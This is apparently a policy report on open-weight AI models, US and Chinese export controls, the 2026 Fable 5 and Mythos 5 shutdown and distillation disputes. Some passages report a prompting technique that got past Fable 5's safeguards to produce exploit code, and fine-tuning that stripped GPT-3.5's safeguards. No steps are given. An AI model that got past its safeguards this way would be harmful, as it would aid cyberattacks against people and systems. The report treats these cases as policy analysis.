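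The US government strengthened the sovereignty argument for open weights in June 2026, when its licence requirement led Anthropic to switch off two models worldwide. The government later reversed the decision, but according to an article in Lawfare, the lost trust will be hard to rebuild. The Japanese developer Sakana advertised a model as offering "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". Even Palantir, an American defence contractor, urged customers around the world to use open-weight models so that they could "control their fate".

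Even rich countries now depend on Chinese weights. Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* reports that configuration files showed Rakuten's model was built on DeepSeek V3. Rakuten developed it under GENIAC, a programme backed by the Japanese government, and the Japanese lab Abeja built another GENIAC model on Alibaba's Qwen. The article says Singapore's Sea-Lion is based on Qwen too, but that may not be true of every version, because Sharma reports that developers of Southeast Asia's flagship models have deliberately mixed American and Chinese bases to avoid relying on either country.

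The Centre for Future Generations objects that a government that uncritically adopts Chinese weights only swaps one dependency for another. Sharma explains that although nobody can take the weights back, a country still needs the developer's next model to keep up, and it needs chips, cloud services and trained engineers to use either model. In 2025 Malaysia announced a "sovereign AI" that consisted of DeepSeek running on Huawei chips, then withdrew the announcement within a day under American pressure.

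The supply of new weights may also shrink. Reuters reported in July 2026 that China's Commerce Ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their most advanced models, according to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank. CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* considers what such limits could mean for countries seeking AI sovereignty. The ministry published draft export controls in October. They cover some models that have at least two trillion weights or rank among the world's top ten, but exempt open-source technology already in the public domain, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*. A new base model of the size Rakuten used would fall below the two-trillion threshold, but could still be covered if it ranked in the top ten.

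If supply stopped, Japan and Singapore would keep their present models and could go on fine-tuning them, but they would lose the improvements they cannot afford to make themselves. This might not matter for years for a model that summarises patient notes in Japanese, but it could matter within months for one that defends a power grid, because attackers would have newer tools. Shivam (2026), in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, describes similar uncertainty among Indian businesses about whether they will be able to use future Chinese releases commercially.

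These countries could switch to another supplier's open models, and Sharma considers their dependence shallow as long as switching is easy. Switching becomes harder as more of their software and engineers' experience is tied to one family of models. It also requires another supplier that still releases open models, and Consensus Drift warns that many national projects would need a new base model if Meta kept its future frontier models closed. Open weights protect a country well against losing the model it already uses, but to secure its future supply it needs several competing publishers or enough computing power to train its own models.

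### Where users go when access is restricted

*The Open Weight Paradox* goes further and argues that restricting open weights could make AI less safe. The reasoning has five steps:

1. Most countries can't train a frontier model, so they must adapt published weights or depend on a foreign service.
2. Capable weights are already in circulation, and no single country can contain them.
3. People who lose legal access will still want the models. Unless somebody offers them a supervised alternative, they will turn to informal copies, offshore providers and smuggled chips.
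4. Regulators can see less of what happens there than they could before.
5. Restricting weights leaves a deeper weakness in place, because people can also fine-tune the safeguards out of a closed model if its developer sells fine-tuning.

Gomes concludes that restriction alone may reduce what governments can see more than it reduces the danger. There is good evidence that people evade restrictions. American prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million of NVIDIA chips between October 2024 and May 2025. In a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders by the research firm Gartner, 69 percent of organisations suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited public AI tools. But neither figure shows how many people the restrictions deterred, and the survey covered public AI tools, not banned weights.

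The claim that regulators would see less after a ban is true of customers who rent a model from a host that keeps records, since they could move to a host abroad. But nobody already supervises people who run the weights on private computers, so a ban would not reduce oversight of them. Other users would switch to closed services, whose developers can monitor them more closely than most hosts do. Gomes objects that this would make countries more dependent on foreign companies, which is a serious problem for their sovereignty but not for safety.

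Gomes cites a 2024 experiment in which Qi and colleagues compromised the safeguards of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model, by fine-tuning it on ten examples through OpenAI's own service for less than 20 cents. This shows that closed models aren't automatically safe. But their developers can still screen customers' training examples, close accounts and stop selling fine-tuning. Developers can do none of this once the weights are public.

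The argument is also much stronger for existing models than for future ones. A ban on K3 might well push its users to less visible, informal copies. But if a developer never publishes a more dangerous model, people have no informal copies to turn to unless someone steals the weights or another developer releases an equivalent. Gomes accepts that some people would try to evade oversight even if governments provided supervised access at subsidised prices, and proposes building safeguards into the chips.

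### Opposing a ban while accepting safety duties

Many opponents of a ban accept some duties on developers. The Manhattan Institute would require an independent evaluation before each scheduled release. Özcan and colleagues want the degree of openness to depend on a rigorous risk assessment. Gomes supports safety tests before release and legal liability for companies that deploy modified models. Brookings opposes rules that penalise open models relative to closed ones, but that position would allow a test that applied equally to both.

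The industry letter's position on pre-release testing is less clear. Its signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" and ask for public investment in evaluation tools, but they don't name any test that a model should pass before release. They want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", which is compatible with checking models before publication if a laboratory test can demonstrate a harm. But if somebody has to be hurt first, the protection would come too late, because nobody can recall an open-weight model. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* criticizes governments from Brussels to Beijing for promoting open models while leaving the risks largely unaddressed, and the letter offers them little help in addressing those risks.

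The signatories do have reason to worry about how governments write such duties, because a rule can prohibit open release without mentioning it. If a law required every developer to monitor its users and shut down dangerous accounts, a closed developer could comply, but one that had published its weights could not. Both could meet a duty to test a model before release.

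## The United States: export controls and limits on Chinese models

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a testing duty of this kind in a statement that Anthropic published on 27 July 2026, the day Moonshot released K3's weights. He would require every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, to undergo safety tests before release. In June, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* had proposed letting the government block models that pose a significant risk of catastrophic harm. In the July statement, Amodei also denied ever having wanted a ban on open-weight models. He wrote that banning their use by American businesses would protect companies like his from competition but wouldn't stop bad actors, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. Instead, he wants the United States to stop selling advanced chips to China and to act against large-scale distillation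 of American models.

Amodei's main fear is that an authoritarian government will build stronger AI than America's, whether or not it publishes the weights. He thinks the most dangerous model may be one that China trains in secret for its army. Open weights matter more to his second fear, that someone will misuse a model for a cyberattack or biological attack. He says testing would have to be global to work, so China would have to agree to it, and he doesn't claim that American rules would be enough on their own.

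Trump administration officials are more concerned with theft. Michael Kratsios, the president's technology adviser, wrote that distillation plays a vital role when developers use it to make smaller models, but that "large-scale, covert industrial distillation" of American technology is unacceptable, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Fox Business that the administration supports open-source models but could sanction foreign developers that steal from American companies, as SiliconANGLE's *US Treasury Secretary Bessent threatens sanctions against Chinese AI model makers* reported. Theft and danger are separate problems, however, because a developer could train a dangerous model without copying anyone, and a distilled model could be harmless.

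Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) notes that developers of closed models would benefit from stricter treatment of open ones. It reports that critics, including the Trump adviser David Sacks, warn of regulatory capture, in which rules meant to improve safety entrench the largest companies. Amodei partly answers them by exempting less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities. But a start-up that built a model strong enough to compete with Anthropic's would still have to pass the tests.

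### What counts as an export

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations, which require a licence to send certain goods, software and technology abroad. BIS can add an item to a public control list, or it can send one company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately and without public consultation. If a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States, the regulations treat this as an export to that person's home country, known as a "deemed export". This rule doesn't apply to permanent residents.

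It isn't obvious how these rules apply to an AI model. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, distinguishes between controls on the weights, on the model's answers and on access to the running model:

- **Weights** fit the law best, because they are the technology itself. A control on them would cover a foreign engineer who works with the weights at Anthropic, but it wouldn't affect ordinary customers, who never receive them.
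- **Answers** may also count. The regulations define technology to include information necessary to develop or use other controlled items, so instructions for building a controlled cyberattack tool could require a licence.
- **Access** is the hardest to fit. Export controls haven't traditionally applied to foreigners who use American software over the internet. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend them to remote use, which suggests that many lawmakers thought the existing law didn't cover it.

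Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* also questions whether access can be controlled as an export. It notes BIS's 2016 explanation that potential access to technology doesn't amount to releasing it. Commerce's best reply may be that a customer who collects enough of a model's answers can reproduce some of its abilities, a process called distillation. But engineers can also reconstruct a program's source code from its object code, the version that computers run, and the regulations still exclude object code from deemed exports.

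The regulations do not cover published material, so an American company needs no licence to send abroad a model that anyone can already download. Harvard Law Review suggests that Anthropic could have invoked this exclusion for its own models, though the argument looks weak for a model whose weights Anthropic never published. It is much stronger for OpenAI's gpt-oss models. Oddly, a developer might need a licence to send its weights to one foreign customer but not after giving them to everybody. It is less clear whether Commerce could require a licence before the first upload, while the weights are still private.

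The Biden administration avoided that problem. Its January 2025 rule created a control category, 4E091, for the weights of certain advanced closed models and excluded published weights, as the forum post *The Open Weight Paradox* describes. Just Security's *Export Controls on Open-Source Models Will Not Win the AI Race* attributes the exclusion partly to the backlash against a California safety bill that had included open models.

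Rozenshtein writes that President Trump rescinded the rule as soon as he retook office, but the Harvard Law Review cites a Commerce Department announcement dated 13 May 2025, almost four months after the inauguration. With the rule gone, the control list had no category for model weights. Senator Josh Hawley proposed a far broader law that would have banned exporting any AI model to China or importing any from it, including open-source ones.

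### The encryption cases

A law against publishing weights would also have to survive a challenge under the First Amendment, which protects free speech. The closest precedents come from the 1990s, when the government restricted exports of encryption software because it feared that foreign enemies would use it to hide their messages. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, sued in 1995 after the State Department told him that he needed an export licence to publish an encryption program he had written. The government later moved most encryption controls to the Commerce Department, which denied electronic encryption code the usual exclusion for published material. The government could try to deny weights that exclusion too.

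In 1999 a panel of the federal appeals court in San Francisco ruled two to one for Bernstein in *Bernstein v. Department of Justice*. The majority held that programmers use source code to express ideas and that the licensing system was a prior restraint, meaning that people needed the government's permission before they could speak. Officials had broad discretion to refuse a licence, with no firm deadline and no court review. The full appeals court later agreed to rehear the case and withdrew the panel's opinion. The government relaxed its rules in January 2000, before the rehearing took place, so the ruling never became binding precedent. Later that year another appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* that the First Amendment protects source code, but left open whether national security could justify the restrictions.

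The publisher of an AI model has a weaker claim under these cases than Bernstein had. The judges in his case stressed that people read source code, and they declined to say that all software is speech. Nobody can read billions of weights that way, so the government could argue that publishing them is more like handing out a machine. A developer could reply that researchers publish weights to share their results and that other researchers study those weights.

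The judges' objections to the licensing procedure may matter more. A law that gave officials clear criteria and a deadline, and let developers appeal to a court, would be much easier to defend than a private letter. Amodei's testing duty would need the same protections if the government could forbid publication because of a failed test.

The Berman Amendment protects speech within sanctions law by preventing the president from using emergency economic powers to restrict "informational materials". In *Legion Legaltech v. United States*, filed on 23 June 2026, the plaintiff argues that Anthropic's model qualifies. If a court accepted that argument for a closed model, it would be hard to deny the same protection to weights that anyone can download.

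### The shutdown of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released the two models on 9 June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they share the same underlying model but have different safeguards. Fable 5 has strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 has fewer and went only to trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. Researchers at Amazon then found a way to prompt Fable 5 that got past its safeguards. Fable 5 identified several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit one.

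Sacks said the technique could make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the technique exposed only minor vulnerabilities that other public models could also find.

On the evening of 12 June, Anthropic received an "is informed" letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required a licence before any foreigner, anywhere in the world, could use either model, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg report reprinted by News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The regulation Lutnick cited concerns military-intelligence users in a few countries, such as Russia and China, but his letter covered foreigners of every nationality, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models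 off for everyone.

Days earlier, Amodei had called for a government power to block dangerous models, with protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". The letter offered little such protection. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, later told a House committee that other departments hadn't formally reviewed the letter because such letters don't require their approval (S&P Global, 2026). He said Commerce had based the decision on its own evaluation of the risks. Members of both parties criticised BIS's approach, and the committee's senior Democrat, Gregory Meeks, complained that the government increasingly made policy through private letters to individual companies.

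Access returned in two stages. On 26 June, Lutnick let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again but reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (Axios, 2026). *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the list had more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Commerce lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, and Anthropic made it available worldwide the next day.

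By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the Amazon technique more than 99 percent of the time. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Anthropic promised the government early access to test future models and their safeguards.

Anthropic also tested other models and found that all of them could write the same attack demonstration that had alarmed the government. These included Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, which Lutnick's letter did not cover. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but if it is right, the order denied foreigners an ability they could easily get elsewhere. A control on Mythos 5 alone would be easier to justify, since Anthropic itself says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits software vulnerabilities better than any other model.

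### Did customers move to Chinese models?

On 13 June, the day after the shutdown, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under the permissive MIT licence and advertised it as a model that companies in any country could download and run themselves. The next day, Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model based on Alibaba's Qwen. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) calls Z.ai's release the market's reply to Washington and says the timing of these announcements was no coincidence. CEPA, a Washington think tank, claims that the shutdown hurt cyber defenders while Chinese competitors gained ground.

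Z.ai couldn't have trained GLM-5.2 overnight, so it would presumably have released the model soon anyway, though it may well have timed or worded its announcement to take advantage of the shutdown. The release also doesn't show that customers switched. Graylin and Rosenwasser cite the growth of Chinese models on OpenRouter, but that growth began in late 2024 and can't show what happened during the 19 days when Fable 5 was unavailable. Anthropic's customers could instead have used its older models or OpenAI's. GLM-5.2 was probably a poor substitute for Fable 5 on the hardest tasks, since CAISI rated it about six months behind the American frontier.

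Measuring displacement would require following the same customers before, during and after the shutdown. The evidence for a loss of trust is better, because a foreign company now knows that Washington can take away an American closed model overnight for reasons unrelated to the company. Such a company might keep a copy of GLM-5.2 as a backup even if it went straight back to Fable 5 in July.

### The dispute over distillation

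Export controls restrict what leaves the United States, so they do little to keep Chinese weights out. The government has other powers over foreign technology, but they mostly affect the developer or its American customers.

| Power | Whom it restricts | Likely effect on a published Chinese model |
|---|---|---|
| Entity List | Companies that supply the listed developer with American goods or technology | Makes it harder to train the next model; Americans can still download the present one |
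| Financial sanctions | Americans who do business with the developer | Block payments and contracts; the exception for informational materials might protect the weights |
| Emergency order on foreign communications technology, from 2019 | Americans who buy or use technology from foreign adversaries | Could prohibit business use if Commerce found a security risk |
| Federal supply-chain law, from 2018 | Federal agencies and their suppliers | Can remove the model from government systems |

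After Moonshot announced K3 on 16 July, officials accused it of distilling Fable 5. Kratsios wrote that the company had built "a sophisticated internal platform" for distilling American models, and Bessent said that "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table", according to Lawfare. Anthropic had already accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese laboratories of illicitly extracting Claude's abilities, according to PBS's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies exploiting AI models*.

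The dates limit how much Fable 5 could have contributed to K3. Fable 5 was publicly available from 9 to 12 June and again from 1 July, which gave Moonshot about 18 days before it announced K3. That might be long enough to collect answers for a final stage of training, but not to build a model of 2.8 trillion weights from scratch. Moonshot could also have distilled older American models over a much longer period. Amodei thinks that distillation can bring Chinese developers within a few months of the American frontier, but not level with it or ahead.

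China's Ministry of Commerce replied on 27 July that developers in both countries commonly use distillation (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, 2026, in translation). Kratsios accepts that distillation can be legitimate, so the dispute is over whether Moonshot obtained the answers covertly and on what scale. In September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA jointly warned of "industrial-scale" campaigns. They named Moonshot, DeepSeek, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and thought the Chinese government probably knew what the companies were doing.

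Kratsios separately accused Moonshot of illegally acquiring NVIDIA's advanced Blackwell chips. Schwartz reports in *U.S. Investigates Chinese AI Companies' Access to Chips Amid Moonshot Accusations* that BIS opened a formal investigation into Chinese companies' access to American chips, but that an official described talks about putting Moonshot on the Entity List as preliminary. As of mid-July, BIS hadn't added anyone to the list since October 2025, its longest pause since 2008. Adding Moonshot might still deter other developers from distilling American models.

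### Open models exempt from testing

Trump's executive order of 2 June asked for a voluntary system in which developers could show new models to the government up to 30 days before release. On 4 August, officials told American companies at a closed meeting that the system wouldn't cover open-weight models, including Chinese ones, according to unnamed sources cited in the Straits Times' *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. The government hadn't published the framework at the time. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said that a formal regulatory regime would strangle innovation and be obsolete within 48 hours.

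The system was voluntary, so the exemption didn't free Moonshot from any legal duty. The government can also test open-weight models without their developers' help, as CAISI already does, but only after release, when anyone can download them. The exemption gives up the chance to find a danger before then, which is hard to justify if the purpose of testing is safety. MacCarthy argues that open models shouldn't be exempt from requirements to reduce risk.

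American developers of closed models have much less freedom to ignore the system. Kessler told Congress that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the executive order's procedure. For a closed American model, those tools include another letter like the one Anthropic received. The government has no comparable way to stop Moonshot from publishing its next model. Bessent has proposed an independent regulator that would give companies a significant say over safety reviews, but it too would need China's cooperation to test a Chinese model before release.

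### The removal of DeepSeek from civilian agencies

The government has more control over its own computers. On 24 July, Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin signed Exclusion and Removal Order 2026-01, which directs federal civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek products. The order became public on 19 October, the day before the notice appeared in the Federal Register. International Business Times UK's *US Orders DeepSeek Off Government Systems* (2026), ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products* (2026) and MeriTalk's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI Products* give the July date, but CyberScoop's *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* dates Mullin's letter to 26 June.

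The order requires civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek products and to remove any they already have. It exempts national security systems, which fall under separate authorities. An agency can request an exception, for example if removal would disrupt essential work. The order doesn't restrict private businesses or individuals (The Korea Times, *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies*, 2026).

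Most of Mullin's reasons concern DeepSeek's own app and online service, which collect personal information and send users' questions to servers in China, where the government has broad access to companies' data. An agency could avoid sending anything to China by running DeepSeek's weights on its own computers. But the order also covers "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations", according to the notice quoted in TechRadar's *DeepSeek AI tools banned from US government agency systems*.

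Mullin warned that the models themselves might contain malware or other vulnerabilities, but the research he cited found flaws in DeepSeek's iPhone app. CrowdStrike found that politically sensitive words made DeepSeek-R1 write less secure code, which would have been a better reason to distrust the weights.

Agencies may also have trouble finding every product the order covers, because a supplier may not know which model its product is based on. The order does not cover Kimi K3, Qwen or GLM, although the security agencies' September warning also named their developers.

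Private companies continued to offer Chinese models. Global Times (2026), a Chinese state newspaper, reported that Microsoft already offered DeepSeek-R1 through its cloud service and that Amazon added Z.ai's GLM-5.3 to its cloud service in October. The removal order protects federal data from one developer's products but does little to prevent the misuse that worries Amodei, because criminals can run a model on computers outside the government.

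### Chips in overseas data centres

Chip controls work earlier, by making the next model harder to train. On 16 November the Commerce Department announced a rule to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in other countries' data centres. According to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, a digest of other outlets' reports, exporters now need a licence to ship such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, unless the company has its headquarters in the United States. The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States went ahead.

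Amodei considers chip controls the most efficient way to keep China from overtaking the United States, because China can't make enough advanced chips itself. Graylin and Rosenwasser reply that Chinese developers narrowed the gap during three years of tightening controls, and that the restrictions may have encouraged China to develop cheaper models and its own chips. After Washington approved limited sales of NVIDIA's H200 chip, Beijing discouraged Chinese laboratories from buying it. But the narrowing gap doesn't prove that the controls failed, since Chinese developers might have caught up faster with unlimited chips. Moonshot reportedly has an agreement with Alibaba to use about 20,000 NVIDIA chips, so it still depends on American hardware for much of its work.

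Chinese developers may also be able to get around the November rule by renting chips in Malaysia, where an American cloud company can still equip a data centre without the new licence. The rule would achieve little if they could. Preventing this requires control over remote access, which the law covers poorly and which the House tried to address in January. The policy may also change before it has much effect. According to Head Topics, Trump told Fox News in November that China might be able to buy Blackwell chips in two or three years, once newer chips have overtaken them.

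## China: support for open release and proposed export licences

A shortage of chips gives Chinese developers a reason to publish their models. A company that offers a model only through its own service needs enough chips to serve every customer. When Moonshot published Kimi K3, other companies were selling access within a day, on hardware that Moonshot didn't have to supply. American chip controls can therefore limit how many customers a Chinese company serves without limiting how many people use its models.

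ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, adds that companies still catching up with the American leaders earned trust by publishing their models. They gave up revenue in exchange for users around the world, well-known brands and a real chance to compete. Engineers at rival Chinese companies can also study one another's published designs, which should spare them some expensive experiments.

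The Chinese government supports open release. At the Shanghai conference in July, Xi Jinping called open-source AI a "historic opportunity", and the Commerce Ministry says it wants to build an open-source ecosystem and help poorer countries develop AI. But the government also wants to protect Chinese technology. In a 2020 speech quoted by ChinaTalk, Xi said that protecting intellectual property affects national security because China has to safeguard the core technologies it has developed itself. Publishing a model's weights gives away only some of this technology, since most Chinese developers keep their training data and code private.

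Chinese officials have already intervened to keep a company's technology out of foreign hands. In December 2025 Meta agreed to buy Manus, a Chinese start-up that had moved to Singapore and made AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. The Commerce Ministry reviewed the deal, and a security review led by China's main economic planning agency then forced the companies to reverse it. Officials relied on their power over investments in that case, but in October 2026 the government proposed to control the technology directly.

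### Announcement 48

On 16 October the Commerce Ministry and the Ministry of Science and Technology published Announcement 48, a proposal to add 40 technologies to China's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports. The Commerce Ministry has revised the catalogue several times since 2001. In 2020, according to The Straits Times, it added algorithms after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless it sold its American business. More recent additions have mostly concerned rare earths, magnets and battery materials, in which China dominates world production.

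Of the 40 new entries, 23 concern AI, 12 solar power and five biomedicine. In *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), a guide for AI companies on the draft, the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal counts six AI technologies whose export would be banned and 17 that would need a licence.

The bans cover AI that writes malicious code and keeps changing it to escape detection, if the AI meets certain thresholds and could attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. They also cover high-performance agents built for those systems, and large models trained on China's "core data", the most sensitive category in Chinese data law. The licensed technologies include tools that find software vulnerabilities, designs for advanced chips, methods of linking more than 10,000 accelerators, and translation software for China's minority languages.

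The most important entry for open weights covers the "core technology" of large models. This includes the weights, key checkpoints (copies of the weights saved partway through training), the source code, the architecture, and methods for making training and use more efficient.

### Which models would need a licence

Accounts of the criteria differ. According to The Straits Times, the draft would restrict models that are both trained on "important data" and either have at least two trillion parameters or rank among the world's top ten. If so, a developer could avoid the licence for a model of any size by keeping such data out of its training. But Jincheng Tongda & Neal, working from the annex to the announcement, treat important data and technical capability as separate grounds for control. So do two guides for foreign companies, National Law Review's *China’s Proposed Biopharma and AI Technology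 Export Controls* (2026) and Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026).

The lawyers are almost certainly right. The draft has exceptions for some models trained on important data, and Jincheng Tongda & Neal point out that a model which qualifies for one can still need a licence because of its size or ranking. That would make little sense if a model had to meet both conditions in the first place. A large model would therefore need a licence if any one of the following were true:

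- its developer trained it on important data and no exception applies;
- its training took at least 10^26 floating-point operations (FLOP);
- it has at least two trillion parameters;
- it ranks among the world's top ten at the time of export.

China's cyberspace regulator defines important data broadly, as information whose leak could endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public safety. One exception covers important data that anyone can lawfully obtain. Another allows important data to make up as much as 0.1 percent of the training data, provided that it hasn't substantially improved the model's ability to develop core technology in the field concerned, that the developer has taken security measures, and that the model doesn't reproduce the data in its answers. If the ministries measure that share in tokens, a training set of 30 trillion tokens could include 30 billion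 tokens of important data.

The computing threshold would have no immediate effect. ChinaTalk cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI that the largest Chinese training runs used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, a fifth of the threshold, and that no Chinese model released by 20 October had reached it. The threshold is the same as the one in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and in the American export rule on model weights that the Trump administration rescinded.

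The parameter threshold affects Chinese developers much more, because many of them build mixture-of-experts models like K3. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per token for each weight the token passes through. In K3, each token passes through 104 billion of the 2.8 trillion weights, so the model would reach 10^26 FLOP only after about 160 trillion tokens. If every token passed through all 2.8 trillion, about 6 trillion tokens would be enough. A limit on computation alone would therefore miss some very large Chinese models.

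Epoch AI counts only four Chinese models released since mid-2024 with more than two trillion parameters: Kimi K3, Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen 3.8. That number will probably grow quickly. Alibaba said in September that it planned models of 5 to 10 trillion parameters, and ChinaTalk expects the next releases from DeepSeek, Z.ai, Xiaomi and Meituan to exceed two trillion. A developer could also deliberately keep a model just below the threshold. The Commerce Ministry says it will remove technologies from the catalogue once they are no longer advanced, so it may raise the threshold as models grow.

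The ranking criterion is the vaguest. The draft refers to mainstream testing organisations and large industry platforms without naming any, and different rankings often disagree. A developer would have to consider overall performance, specialised abilities, worldwide usage, safety and training efficiency, and ChinaTalk thinks a top-ten place on any one of these could be enough to require a licence. A cheap model of modest ability might then need a licence because it is widely used abroad, but no longer need one a few months later, after newer models had overtaken it.

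### What would count as an export

In answers to reporters' questions, the Commerce Ministry said that the main test is whether restricted technology moves from inside China to outside it. IT之家's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026), on a Chinese technology news site, reprints the answers in full. For a model that meets one of the licence criteria, they lead to these results:

| What the developer does | Proposed treatment |
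|---|---|
| Lets foreigners use the model through an app, a website or a programming interface | No technology-export licence |
| Puts a "lightweight" version on customers' own devices | No technology-export licence, but the ministry hasn't defined "lightweight" |
| Gives a foreign customer unpublished weights to run | Licence |
| Runs the model in its own cloud abroad | Licence, which may be automatic |
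| Publishes the weights for the first time | Licence, under a proposed automatic procedure |
| Supplies weights that are already public | Outside the AI controls |

The Chinese draft focuses on the movement of weights and does not restrict foreigners' use of models whose weights stay under the developer's control. The American government did nearly the reverse in June, when a letter from Commerce Secretary Lutnick stopped foreigners from using two models whose weights never left Anthropic's control.

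The draft also addresses whether a developer needs permission to publish weights that are still private, which American export law leaves unclear. According to National Law Review, the exclusion for public technology doesn't cover a first release, because the weights aren't public yet. The developer would need a licence before uploading them, though nobody would need one afterwards.

How much this would hinder releases depends on the automatic procedure. The ministry says that developers would "basically" be able to export as soon as they report a release. The word "basically" leaves officials some room to delay a release. Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*, an English account in the state press, omits it. The ministries haven't yet settled who would qualify or how the procedure would work. Shivam quotes Alex Colville, an analyst at the Australian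 Strategic Policy Institute, who says the practical meaning of the promise is unclear.

The ordinary procedure suits commercial contracts better than open releases. A company that wants to export restricted technology has to obtain a letter of intent before it starts serious negotiations, and then a licence. But a developer that posts a model on Hugging Face has no contract and doesn't know who will download it.

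Foreign businesses that want to run an unpublished model on their own servers could have more trouble than those waiting for an open release. National Law Review advises that a contract for a hosted service may be easier to carry out than one that requires delivering the weights. A bank in Jakarta that wanted its own copy to keep its data private might therefore end up sending its questions to a server in China. Colville also thinks the rules could delay or prevent partnerships in which foreign cloud companies host the most capable Chinese models.

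### Registration since October

One part of Announcement 48 took effect immediately. Until the revised catalogue comes into force, companies must register with the Commerce Ministry before exporting any of the 40 listed technologies, and must also register exports they had begun but not finished by 16 October. The requirement covers selling the technology to a foreigner, licensing it for use abroad and letting a foreign owner take control of it, and the ministry can add other cases. The rule on foreign control would apply to a deal like Meta's purchase of Manus.

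Registration doesn't require the ministry's approval, and companies judge for themselves whether their technology is on the list. ChinaTalk found no earlier revision of the catalogue that came with an interim requirement like this, and thinks Beijing wants better data before it decides what to license. The registration form has a space for exports made without a contract, which may be meant for open releases.

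DeepSeek and MiniMax were among the first to comply. On 22 October an account run by the state broadcaster said that both had registered smoothly and then completed open releases and overseas licensing, according to IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*. This was within a week of the announcement, so registration evidently needn't cause a long delay. But the broadcaster had good reason to publicise cases that went smoothly, and its report wouldn't include a developer that had quietly postponed a release.

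DeepSeek registered even though none of its models had more than two trillion parameters as of 20 October. It may have expected a top-ten ranking, been preparing a larger model, or preferred to register when in doubt. If other companies are equally cautious, the ministry will learn about many releases that fall outside the draft's criteria.

Weights published before the final rules take effect will never need a licence, because they will already be public. ChinaTalk expects this to encourage companies to release their largest models sooner, which would leave less time for testing.

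The public could comment on the draft until 15 November. Akin's guide, published on 20 November, still describes the additions as proposals. But it also describes the deadline as upcoming, so it is poor evidence of what the ministries did after the comment period ended.

### Kimi K3 under the draft rules

K3 meets the parameter criterion by a wide margin, but Moonshot published its weights on 27 July, almost three months before the announcement, so the exclusion for public technology applies to them. Moonshot can keep supplying the weights to anyone, a hosting company in Texas can keep selling access to the model, and Red Hat or NVIDIA can keep making smaller versions of it.

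The exclusion wouldn't cover anything Moonshot kept private. If a foreign carmaker asked for K3's training code, an earlier checkpoint or an unpublished fine-tuned version, these would probably count as core technology of a model with more than two trillion parameters, so Moonshot would need a licence to hand them over. It wouldn't need a licence to let the carmaker use the fine-tuned version through a service run from China.

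If the proposed rules had applied in July, Moonshot could still have launched K3 through its apps and paid service on 16 July without a licence. It would have needed a licence, presumably an automatic one, before uploading the weights on 27 July. Choosing ModelScope, the Chinese site, over Hugging Face might not have avoided this requirement, because the ministry lists open release itself among the exports that would get an automatic licence, and foreigners can download from either site.

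If Moonshot had trained K3 on core data, it couldn't lawfully have published the weights, because the model would have been banned technology, for which the ministries offer no automatic licence. Outsiders couldn't have checked, since Moonshot hasn't disclosed what it trained K3 on. If the company had published the weights anyway, the exclusion for public technology might have applied to every later copy. Akin reads the exclusion as covering all 23 AI entries, including the bans. The ministry could have punished Moonshot but, like any other government, would have had trouble controlling the file after its release.

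K3's publication would not exempt a successor from the rules. Moonshot would have to register the new model during the interim period, or apply for a licence once the final rules took effect. Either way, the Chinese government would learn of the release beforehand, which the American government cannot count on for an open-weight model.

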